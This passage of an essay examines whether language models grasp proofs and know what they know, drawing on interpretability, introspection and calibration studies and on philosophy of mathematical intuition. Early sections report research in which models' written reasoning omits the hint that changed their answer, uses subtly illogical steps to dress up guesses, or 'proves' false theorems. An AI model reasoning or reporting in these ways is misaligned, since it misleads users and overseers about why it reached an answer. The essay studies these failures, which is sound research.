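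In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Ingrid would be doing the same if she showed people the multiplication without mentioning her lucky numbers.

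This also happens when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and then whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did so in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04 per cent. The researchers also found that, on hard competition problems, models sometimes used a subtly illogical step to make a guess look like a rigorous result. This finding bears most directly on proofs, and it fits what First Proof's referees saw at the hardest steps.

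Written reasoning is sometimes necessary, since the limits on a single forward pass imply that a model can't do long calculations without it. Wang reviews the evidence from both sides and concludes that, in ordinary use, a model's activations explain its reasoning better than the text does. In one of the results reviewed, researchers could tell from a reasoning model's activations whether its answer would be correct before it had finished writing the argument, so they could stop it early with little loss of accuracy. The text becomes important again when the task can't be done without the written steps, for instance because a separate program executes them.

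A long proof should be nearer to that end of the range. Nobody thinks a model can hold the proof of a new theorem in one forward pass, so later lines must depend on earlier ones. But the model may have settled on the theorem before writing any lines, especially if the prompt said it was true, in which case its belief in the theorem would not depend on the proof it wrote.

Wang also says that a decisive experiment would require changing the content of a step that matters while keeping the amount of computation the same, then checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

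### No grasp, or uneven grasp?

One can read all these failures as evidence that models don't grasp proofs at all. On this reading, a model produces text that resembles proofs so closely that many of the results are valid, but the false proofs and misdescribed strategies reveal the lack of understanding. Or one can read the failures as we would in people, as signs of a grasp that is real in some places and missing in others.

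People fail in similar ways, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight mathematics undergraduates to judge whether each of four attempts to prove a short theorem about divisibility by 3 was a proof. The students' first judgements were about as accurate as chance. After they had reconsidered the attempts during an interview, about four in five of their judgements were right. People are also poor at reporting their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right and said they chose it for its quality.

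A failure rate alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two readings. The choice depends on whether the failures have a pattern that a partial grasp would explain.

Several results suggest that models can grasp a proof. Tsui's models caught most of the errors they had missed after one word was added, as the Seldens' students did after being asked to look again. A word like "Wait" contains no mathematics, so the models could already find the errors but needed a prompt to do it. In *BrokenMath*, models were more likely to accept a false theorem when they couldn't prove the true theorem it was altered from. If models only produced text that resembles proofs, there would be no obvious reason for this, since the altered problems look much alike. It is what one would expect if a model that can follow the real argument notices that it doesn't lead to the altered conclusion. Three systems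 also adapted Schwartz's proof to maps his theorem doesn't cover, which required knowing which steps relied on the original assumptions.

If grasp is a matter of abilities, as Avigad proposes, these results make it very hard to maintain that no model ever grasps any part of a proof. They don't show that the models' grasp is much like ours. The Potemkin experiments are the best evidence of a difference, because they found that models can have one ability while lacking another that nearly always accompanies it in people. A referee who reads an elegant third page in a human proof can infer that the writer probably understood the second page. That inference is unsafe with a machine's proof, so each part needs its own check.

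The addition study found that a model can have a reliable skill and still describe it falsely. So the quality of a model's explanation doesn't show whether it has the skill. The computability proof with the wrong summary may be a similar case, in which one process guided the steps and another wrote the summary. This weakens every test that relies on asking a model to explain itself, and favours tests that make it do something, such as finding the error, rejecting the false version or adapting the argument.

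None of these tests shows whether a model accepts a theorem because of its proof. To test this, one could have a model correctly prove a theorem that no model has seen, of the kind that First Proof collects. One would then change a line of the proof in the model's own text so that the argument fails and can't easily be repaired, and in a control condition change a line harmlessly. The prompt would have to leave open whether the theorem is true, because otherwise the model could accept the theorem based on the prompt. If the model accepted the theorem because of the proof, it would withdraw the theorem or look for another argument after the damaging change but not after the harmless one. A model that noticed the damage and still asserted the theorem would have understood the proof well enough to find the fault, but would believe the theorem for some other reason.

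## Can a language model tell which logical truths it knows?

A language model that states a theorem correctly might be like Albert, who gave the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death but thought he was guessing. In such cases, being "aware" of a conclusion can mean having access to it, that is, being able to report it, reason from it and act on it. It can also mean knowing that one knows it. Albert lacked this second kind of awareness. Awareness logic uses the word in a third sense, and whether access brings conscious experience is a separate question.

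### How to test for access

The philosopher Ned Block introduced the notion of access in 1995. Suppose Ben divides 1591 by 37 and gets 43. He has access to this result, so he can tell someone about it, stop trying other primes, and conclude that 1591 isn't prime. His brain also works out how hard to grip the pencil, but he can't report that result or use it in an argument.

Researchers can test a language model for access in three steps. First, they find a conclusion that the model has reached in its activations but not written. Next, they replace it with a different conclusion, changing as little else as they can. Finally, they check whether the model's reports and later reasoning change to match. The new answer has to be the one that follows from the replacement, since almost any damage to a network can change its answers.

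Brauer and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the equations that DeepSeek V3 solved after a row of dots. In 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, they copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into the other. This changed the answer 35 per cent of the time. In 6 per cent of cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the copied value. That answer's typical rank among the possible next tokens rose from 236th to 15th. The activations at the dots therefore affected the answer. But most of the changed answers were wrong, so this is only modest evidence that the model could reason from the new value.

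### Reading what a model is ready to say

In a larger study, Anthropic tried to find everything a model has access to at a given moment. The study draws on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as an account of the human mind. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and information becomes accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes accessible thoughts as those we can put into words, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

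Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the first of these properties. Write *h* for a model's activations at some layer and token, and *h′* for its activations at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in *h* would change *h′*, and averaged the result over positions in 1,000 passages of text:

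*J = average of ∂h′/∂h*

They used this matrix to obtain, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. Averaging over many passages identifies what the model is generally ready to output, rather than what one passage makes it output. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can reproduce. It accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, and about 25 directions were typically active at once.

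The lens showed some silent arithmetic. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order.

To test whether the models used such values, the researchers swapped one direction for another. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" for the one for "ant", it answered 6, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On 50 two-hop questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the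 animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Accessible information should also be available for many purposes. The researchers tested this by making the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts about an item, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, which makes the method less useful for studying theorems of arithmetic. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match how it represents numbers.

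### Using information without having access to it

The most useful experiment for telling access from mere use concerned the width of lines. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of how many characters a line has. The researchers replaced any count in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding count in the sixties and gave the model three tasks with the same passage:

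| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | line breaks in about the right place | no change |
| Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

The same pattern held across eleven passages. When the model only had to continue the text, the count didn't appear in the J-space, though the model was clearly using it. When the question required the count, it appeared there, and changing it changed the answer. So a network can rely on a fact in one task without having access to it, and gain access when another task requires it.

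The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, and so didn't have to hold them internally, than when it had to answer at once.

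Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs several of the functions that global workspace theory assigns to the brain's workspace. They don't claim that models reproduce the brain's architecture, and they take no position on subjective experience. The lens covers only concepts with one-token names, and the researchers don't know what makes a representation enter the J-space.

The paper also acknowledges that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. This limitation matters a great deal for logical truths, because a logical truth such as "if A, then T" is a connection between statements. Finding T in the J-space after the model has read A would be evidence that the model has access to the conclusion, but the same words could appear if it merely associated T with A. Even when the values 21, 42 and 49 appear in order, they show that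 the model has access to three numbers, but not that it has access to the fact that the last must be right if the first two are.

### How much of a workspace is it?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate essays assessing the study, all invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory's account of the brain, are enthusiastic and think the study meets their criterion for global availability.

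Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that some representations are accessible, that the accessible ones form a unified stream, and that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace. They consider the evidence for the first claim strong, but they want more evidence that shared mechanisms control what enters the stream and what it influences. The researchers selected all the J-space directions for their effects on what the model says, so these directions might have wide effects for many unrelated reasons. Saying that a model has access to a particular theorem requires only the first claim.

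Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated what he regards as the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but two results did not fully match. Swapping what the model was about to report had a weak effect, and on two-hop questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda attributes the second result to the questions the model was able to answer. If he is wrong, the evidence that an unspoken step leads to the answer may hold only for some models.

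### Must someone who knows also know that they know?

Access to a theorem doesn't settle whether a system knows that it knows it. Some philosophers have thought that this comes automatically, by what they call the KK principle:

*If an agent knows p, then the agent knows that she knows p.*

Hintikka defended it for a strong sense of knowledge. If it were true, a model that couldn't tell whether it knew a theorem wouldn't know the theorem. Timothy Williamson argued against it in 2000 with the example of Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree. Suppose that the tree is 600 centimetres tall. Magoo can see that it isn't 0 centimetres tall, but his eyesight is too poor to detect a difference of one centimetre, and he knows this about himself. So for every whole number *n*, he knows that if the tree is *n* + 1 centimetres tall, he doesn't know that it isn't *n* centimetres tall. Then:

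1. Magoo knows that the tree isn't *n* centimetres tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. But he also knows that if the tree were *n* + 1 centimetres tall, he wouldn't know it.
4. So he can deduce, and thereby know, that the tree isn't *n* + 1 centimetres tall.

Starting from 0, Magoo can repeat this until he knows that the tree isn't 600 centimetres tall. But the tree is 600 centimetres tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concludes that the KK principle fails. One could instead deny that deduction always extends knowledge, perhaps because small risks of error add up over 600 rounds, or question whether Magoo knows the limits of his eyesight so exactly. Many epistemologists nevertheless reject the KK principle.

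For logical truths, the argument has to put the margin for error in the method, because 1591 couldn't have been prime in the way that the tree could have had another height. Suppose Ben checks proofs by hand reliably enough to gain knowledge from proofs of up to about 200 lines, but slips too often on longer ones. To him, a 200-line proof feels no different from a 201-line one. He can therefore learn a theorem from a proof near the limit without being able to tell that the proof was within it.

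The principle is more plausible for proofs than for knowledge in general. In some justification logics, whenever *t* justifies F, a further expression, written !*t*, justifies the claim that *t* justifies F. This suits formal proofs, which a proof checker can verify. But a person or a model may know a theorem from reports or from an informal argument, where no such check exists. So a model may know a theorem even if its output expresses uncertainty about it.

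### Noticing an injected thought

To know that it knows something, a system needs some information about its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether models have any such information. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed one and correctly name the concept. It also had to recognise the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out from its own words that something odd had happened.

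*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and almost never reported a thought when there was none. For Opus 4.1, injecting the concept worked best about two thirds of the way through the network.

The low rate of false alarms makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation. But an injection might just make the model more inclined to say yes to anything. Against this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a model still detected injections more often than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. After replicating the effect in open models, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2026 that the injected concept may make the text in front of the model seem improbable, and that the model may infer from this that something is wrong. Similarly, a person who finds a familiar street strange may infer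 that she is tired. Her conclusion would be about herself, but she would have inferred it from how the street looks.

The rate of 20 per cent probably understates what models can detect. Rivera and Africa briefly trained models to detect injections. On concepts not used in the training, these models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the open model Qwen-32B usually answered that nothing had happened, but an injection measurably changed the probabilities of its possible answers. The signal was stronger in earlier layers and faded in the last ones, so the model carried information about the injection that its answers usually left out.

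Gurnee and colleagues injected a J-space direction while the model read the question, and the model named the concept in most trials. However, they had started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment tested whether the model could identify the thought but not whether it could detect that one was there.

All these experiments concern single concepts that the experimenters put into the model. To recognise that it knows a theorem, a model would have to assess a conclusion it reached itself and its support for that conclusion, which is much harder than noticing an inserted concept such as "lightning".

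### Confidence in mathematics

A more direct test is to ask a model how sure it is. The model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, that percentage of its answers is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A model can be calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are right. If it solves 70 per cent of the problems in a set and always reports 70 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its confidence is the same for the problems it solved and the ones it didn't. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. This model's discrimination is 50 per cent, the same as chance.

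In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, and it stayed moderately well calibrated on new kinds of question. In the same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The predictions were good, but their calibration got worse on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that later training can damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point after the model had learned to predict text to about 7 points after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

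Training models to reason at length didn't solve this. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, including mathematics problems with necessary information removed. Training for reasoning made models 24 per cent worse on average at declining to answer, and they also got worse at it in mathematics, the subject such training concentrates on. GPT-5 failed similarly in *BrokenMath* when it "proved" false theorems.

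Scoring affects whether a model abstains. Suppose a correct proof earns one mark and a wrong one loses *m* marks. A model that has probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *m*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*). If wrong proofs lose no marks, it should always answer. If they lose three marks, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. First Proof's deductions for wrong answers create this kind of incentive, and Anthropic's system left several problems blank. But the blanks show self-knowledge only if the system would have failed on those problems, which could be tested by making it submit its best attempt at each.

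Two complications are specific to theorems. A model can truthfully report that it hasn't found a proof, but it may have no way to tell whether a longer search would succeed. It can also be rightly confident that a statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is true without knowing it. To find out whether a model can tell which theorems it knows, we have to ask it both how confident it is and what its confidence is based on.

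### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A model's activations may indicate whether its answer is right even when it misreports its confidence, and sometimes before it has finished writing. In 2025 Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether reasoning models' intermediate answers to mathematics and logic problems were correct. The probe was accurate and well calibrated, and stopping a model once the probe classified its answer as correct reduced token use by 24 per cent. Wang also describes probes that recovered a correct representation of a situation from models whose written answers were biased or had been manipulated.

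A probe that predicts when a model is right doesn't show that the model knows it is right. Suppose we train a probe on a model that multiplies numbers of various lengths. The model gets short problems right and long ones wrong, and its activations carry information about the numbers' length. The probe could then predict the model's successes very well from length alone. We would have learned which problems are hard for this model, but the model itself might not connect length with error. A fair comparison would use problems of equal difficulty, or repeated attempts at one problem, some right and some wrong.

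Even a probe that passes this test might detect information that the model does not use. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests this, because the models kept reasoning after the probe could detect that they had the right answer. If the models had fully used this information, they would presumably have stopped. Wang therefore treats results from probes alone as suggestive and gives more weight to experiments that change the activations.

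Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of what a probe detects affects a model's reasoning. For 90 two-hop questions, they built a probe for the unspoken intermediate step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the model's answer to match 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also stopped the swap from affecting the J-space, the figure for the remainder fell to 6 per cent. Most of what the probe detected therefore had almost no effect of its own on this reasoning. In the line-width experiment, however, the model did use information that it had no access to.

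A model would be aware that it is right, in the sense that matters here, if changing its internal sign of correctness also changed the confidence it reported, whether it kept checking, and whether it submitted its proof. Dehaene and Naccache say it would be important to find out whether the J-space carries the model's confidence and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. There is one hint that it carries something of the kind. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a named concept while it copied a sentence, the J-space often contained the concept anyway, along with "damn" and words built on "fail". Each of these appeared in more than 80 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent or less in a version of the model that had only learned to predict text. But they haven't shown that the model's failure to avoid the concept produced these words, and the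 instruction not to think of something may have been enough to produce them.

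## Does grasping a logical truth require conscious experience?

A language model could have access to a theorem, and even know that it had worked the theorem out, without having any conscious experience. Some philosophers think such a model would lack something essential. When people understand why something must be true, it strikes them as true, and on this view that experience gives them warrant to believe it.

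### Seeing that it must be so

Two different circles have at most two points in common. Someone who considers this for the first time will probably imagine two overlapping circles, perhaps slide one across the other, and find it obvious that they can't meet at a third point. Philosophers call this an intuition. Chudnoff explains in *What Intuitions Are Like* that they disagree about which beliefs intuitions can justify. Some think intuitions justify beliefs about numbers and shapes themselves, while others think they justify, at most, beliefs about our own implicit theories of numbers and shapes.

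Chudnoff takes the first side. He thinks the intuition about circles is a conscious experience with two parts. It seems to you that the statement is true, and you also seem to be aware of what makes it true, namely the circles and how they curve. He compares this with seeing a dog whose middle is hidden behind something. It still looks to you as if the dog has a middle, but you don't seem to see the middle itself until the dog steps into the open.

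Seeing the dog gives you a reason to believe it is there, unless you have grounds for doubt. You don't first have to prove that your eyes work. Chudnoff thinks an intuition justifies belief in the same way, because it has the same two parts as seeing. This view might also help with Carroll's Tortoise, who turned every rule Achilles offered him into one more premise. An experience in which a conclusion seems to follow isn't a premise, so it could justify a step without restarting the regress. But the Tortoise could have the experience and still not accept the conclusion.

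John Bengson similarly holds that intuitions present their contents as true, as perceptual experiences do, and that they differ from beliefs, hunches and inclinations to believe. For example, it seems true that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Gottlob Frege built a system of logic on a principle that implies this, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that the principle led to a contradiction: the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it weren't. Many people who know Russell's argument find that the claim about sets still seems true, just as two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after one has measured them. These people no longer believe the claim, so its seeming true isn't a belief. Such a seeming can also be wrong, even about something that looks like a truth of logic.

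In *Intuition in philosophical inquiry*, Bengson (2023) borrows Edmund Husserl's description of intuition as a consciousness of "seizing upon" how things are. Deutsch (2019) objects that Bengson never gives "presentation" a clear meaning, so nobody can evaluate the claim that intuitions are presentations. Richard Manning accepts that perception at least sometimes has the character Chudnoff describes, but doubts that intuition does.

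Another difficulty is explaining how one could be aware of abstract objects. According to Gene Witmer, Chudnoff thinks an experience makes one aware of an object only if it depends on that object and distinguishes it from others. An orange can cause your experience of it, but the circles of geometry can't cause anything, so Chudnoff needs another kind of dependence. Witmer argues that Chudnoff's account of it fails. The problem is worse for logical truths, because one can picture circles, but it is hard to say what one would seem to be aware of in seeing that "if *p* and *q*, then *p*" is true.

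We can also prove the fact about circles without picturing anything. Let one circle have radius *r* and centre (0, 0), and the other radius *s* and centre (*d*, 0). A common point must satisfy both *x*² + *y*² = *r*² and (*x* − *d*)² + *y*² = *s*². Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*dx* − *d*² = *r*² − *s*². If *d* isn't zero, this allows only one value of *x*, and then *y*² = *r*² − *x*² allows at most two values of *y*. If *d* is zero, the radii must differ, so the circles don't meet.

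Someone can follow this proof without seeming to see the circles fail to meet a third time. Chudnoff could reply that each line still has to seem to follow from the one before. This is more plausible than requiring an experience of the whole theorem, which nobody has had for the four-colour theorem. But it makes the required experience much less impressive, since people doing routine algebra often notice hardly any sense of necessity from line to line.

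### Warrant without experience

Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. In Ernest Sosa's related account of intuition, a person feels drawn to accept a statement because they are competent to tell whether such statements are true. On either view, two students who make the same inferences with the same skill both have warrant for the conclusion, even if only one has a vivid sense of seeing that it must be true.

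Laurence BonJour described a case that counts against simple forms of reliabilism. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many philosophers judge that he doesn't know it. Norman may fail to know because he has no reason he could give or check, and having such a reason needn't involve a special experience. A student who can say why each line of the algebra follows has such a reason, whatever she feels.

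There is also evidence that a feeling of insight about one thing can make people more confident about another. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed people claims in which one word was an anagram. People who had an "aha" moment when they solved the anagram tended to rate the claim as more likely to be true, although solving it gave them no evidence for the claim. Defenders of intuition can say that this feeling isn't the experience they mean, since it doesn't include seeming to be aware of what makes the claim true. But then they have to explain how people can tell the two experiences apart.

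Some philosophers doubt that thinking involves any experience of its own. Galen Strawson argued that it does by comparing two people who listen to the news in French, only one of whom understands French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and he attributed the difference to understanding. Jesse Prinz, Peter Carruthers and others reply that imagery, inner speech, emotion and attention can account for the difference. For instance, the French speaker hears the sounds as separate words and pictures what they describe.

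If they are right, the intuition about circles may consist of a mental picture, a silent "of course" and a feeling of confidence. It is hard to see how these could supply the warrant. A picture shows one pair of circles, or a few, while the statement is about every pair. Using the picture properly requires knowing which of its features any other pair would share, and neither the picture nor the confidence provides that knowledge.

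Introspection hasn't settled the dispute. Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random and asks them to note what was in their minds just before each beep. In a study with Christopher Heavey, about a fifth of the samples included a definite thought with no words or images. Sceptics answer that people may overlook faint inner speech, or may infer what they must have been thinking.

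### Mathematics outside consciousness

Henri Poincaré gave the best-known report of mathematical work outside consciousness. In 1908 he recalled how, as a young man, he had worked for weeks on what he called Fuchsian functions and then gone on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

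Poincaré concluded that his mind had kept combining ideas without his knowing it. But he also wrote that unconscious work never delivers the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one, and that the certainty that accompanies such ideas is sometimes mistaken. So by his own account, he still had to prove consciously what the unconscious work had suggested.

Experiments test much simpler mathematics. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who asked people whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5. People answered faster if a number flashed just before, which they hadn't consciously seen, was on the same side of 5. This suggests that the brain can process the meaning of a single number without the person being aware of the number.

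Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, claimed much more. They showed a calculation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye for up to two seconds, while rapidly changing patterns shown to the other eye usually kept participants from seeing it. In two of the experiments, participants then read a visible number aloud. If participants said "two" faster than another number, Sklar and colleagues inferred that they had worked out the answer.

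| Hidden calculation | Visible task | Effect when the answers matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction with three numbers | Read a number aloud | Faster, by about 15 milliseconds in the first experiment |
| Addition with three numbers | Read a number aloud | None |
| Addition with two numbers | Judge a sum such as 9 + 6 = 15 | 3.2% errors instead of 4.4% |

The main problem is how the researchers decided who hadn't seen the calculations. Shanks (2017), in *Regressive research*, examined the first subtraction experiment. When asked whether the first digit was odd or even, 34 of the 42 participants scored above 50 per cent. Sklar and colleagues excluded the 25 who had scored significantly above chance or who reported seeing something, and analysed the other 17. But a low score on one test may be partly bad luck, so some of the 17 may have seen a little of the calculations and responded faster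 because of it.

Shanks simulated 200 participants whose speed and test scores both depended on how much they had seen, plus random noise. No simulated participant could benefit from a calculation without having seen some of it, yet those with low test scores were about 11 milliseconds faster on average when the answers matched. His model predicts a smaller effect in the selected participants than in the whole group, but the actual effect was larger (15 milliseconds against 11). With so few people, that difference could easily be chance.

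Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) replied in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* that Shanks had overestimated the problem, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* responds to them. Other researchers reanalysed the original subtraction data and found that response times barely indicated whether the hidden answer had matched the visible number. Two methods of classifying the trials were right 51 and 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

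Attempts to repeat the result have produced confusing findings. A replication with 94 people at first seemed to show unconscious addition but no subtraction, the reverse of the original pattern. The researchers then found a coding error, and the corrected analysis showed neither, so the paper was withdrawn. A register of replications, FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, lists a 2018 paper by Karpinski and colleagues as a success, though they describe their subtraction effect as weak.

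In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller flashed a hidden instruction, such as "add", and then two hidden digits. People recognised a visible digit as a number faster if it was the sum of the hidden ones, but only when the instruction was "add". If this finding is right, people can read an instruction, keep it in mind and carry it out, all without awareness.

Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, published their plan in advance and repeated this experiment twice, with 126 people each time and three times as many trials per person. The crucial effect accounted for about 16 per cent of the relevant variation in response times in the original data, but 0.2 per cent or less in each replication. The combined new data were about eight times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. In the second replication, people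 did better than chance at identifying hidden stimuli that they said they hadn't seen, so they had processed some information about the stimuli, but they still showed no sign of having added the digits.

Tal and Mudrik also cite a 2009 experiment by Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene, which found that people could perform one elementary operation on an unseen digit but couldn't pass the result on to a second operation. This is the most relevant finding for derivations, in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. Overall, the evidence favours the view that people need consciousness to chain steps together, at least when they haven't consciously seen the starting point. Poincaré's case was different, because he had consciously studied his problem for weeks.

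But people who can't see the digits also can't report them or reason from them at will. They lack both access and experience, so these experiments can't show which of the two the chaining needs. The experiments also tested only human brains. Even if people can't add digits they haven't seen, a system built differently might not need experience to add.

### Lucas, Penrose and the Gödel sentence

In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that human minds can see truths that no machine can prove. Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and connected it with consciousness. The argument relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any formal system F that contains enough arithmetic and whose rules a machine can apply, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G of arithmetic that is true exactly when F doesn't prove G. If F proved G, it would also prove that this proof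 exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

Applied to a human mathematician, the argument runs:

1. If her mind worked like a machine, some formal system F would prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that she can establish.
2. F would be consistent, because she reasons soundly.
3. F couldn't prove its own sentence G.
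4. But she can see that G is true.
5. So F doesn't prove everything that she can establish, and her mind doesn't work like a machine.

Hilary Putnam had already identified the fourth step as the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical abilities, and it might be far too complicated for her to understand, let alone prove consistent. It isn't enough that F's principles seem true to her, since Frege's principles seemed true to him and turned out to be inconsistent.

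Penrose tried to avoid this in 1994 by supposing that the mathematician knows her own reasoning to be sound. If she then learned that F described her reasoning, she would know that F was sound too. David Chalmers replied that a system's unshakeable belief in its own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the system is a machine. We should therefore give up the assumption that she can know her own reasoning to be sound.

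Penrose thinks that seeing the truth of G takes conscious understanding, and that consciousness depends on physical processes no computer can simulate. But even if his argument succeeded, it would show only that mathematicians can do something computers can't. He would need another argument to show that they can do it because they have conscious experience.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's argument of 1980 doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do. He imagined himself in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running one either. He later set out the reasoning like this:

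1. A program consists only of rules for manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have contents, which means that their thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough to give them content.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

The best reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. If anything in the story understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes, and we can't find out whether it does by asking the man. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But one head might contain two systems. The one that answers in Chinese could understand a joke that the English-speaking Searle has missed, so his failure to notice any understanding is evidence only about himself. This reply shows that the story can't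 rule out understanding in the system, though it doesn't prove that the system understands anything.

The third premise is also weakest for logic, because rules about shapes alone might give "and" its meaning, even though it is hard to see how they could make a symbol mean "dog". On a view that goes back to Gerhard Gentzen in the 1930s, the meaning of "and" lies in the rules for using it. One can infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* together with *q*, and can infer either part from the whole. If these rules are all there is to its meaning, a system that reasons by them already has what it needs to grasp that "if *p* and *q*, then *p*" is true. Searle could respond that he might follow the same rules with unfamiliar marks and have no idea that one of them meant "and". This seems right for someone who looks up each move in a book, but less so for someone who has come to use the mark fluently in all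 their reasoning.

### Are language models conscious?

If grasping a truth requires conscious experience, we can't say whether a language model grasps any theorem until we know whether it is conscious. Researchers disagree about whether language models are conscious and about how to find out.

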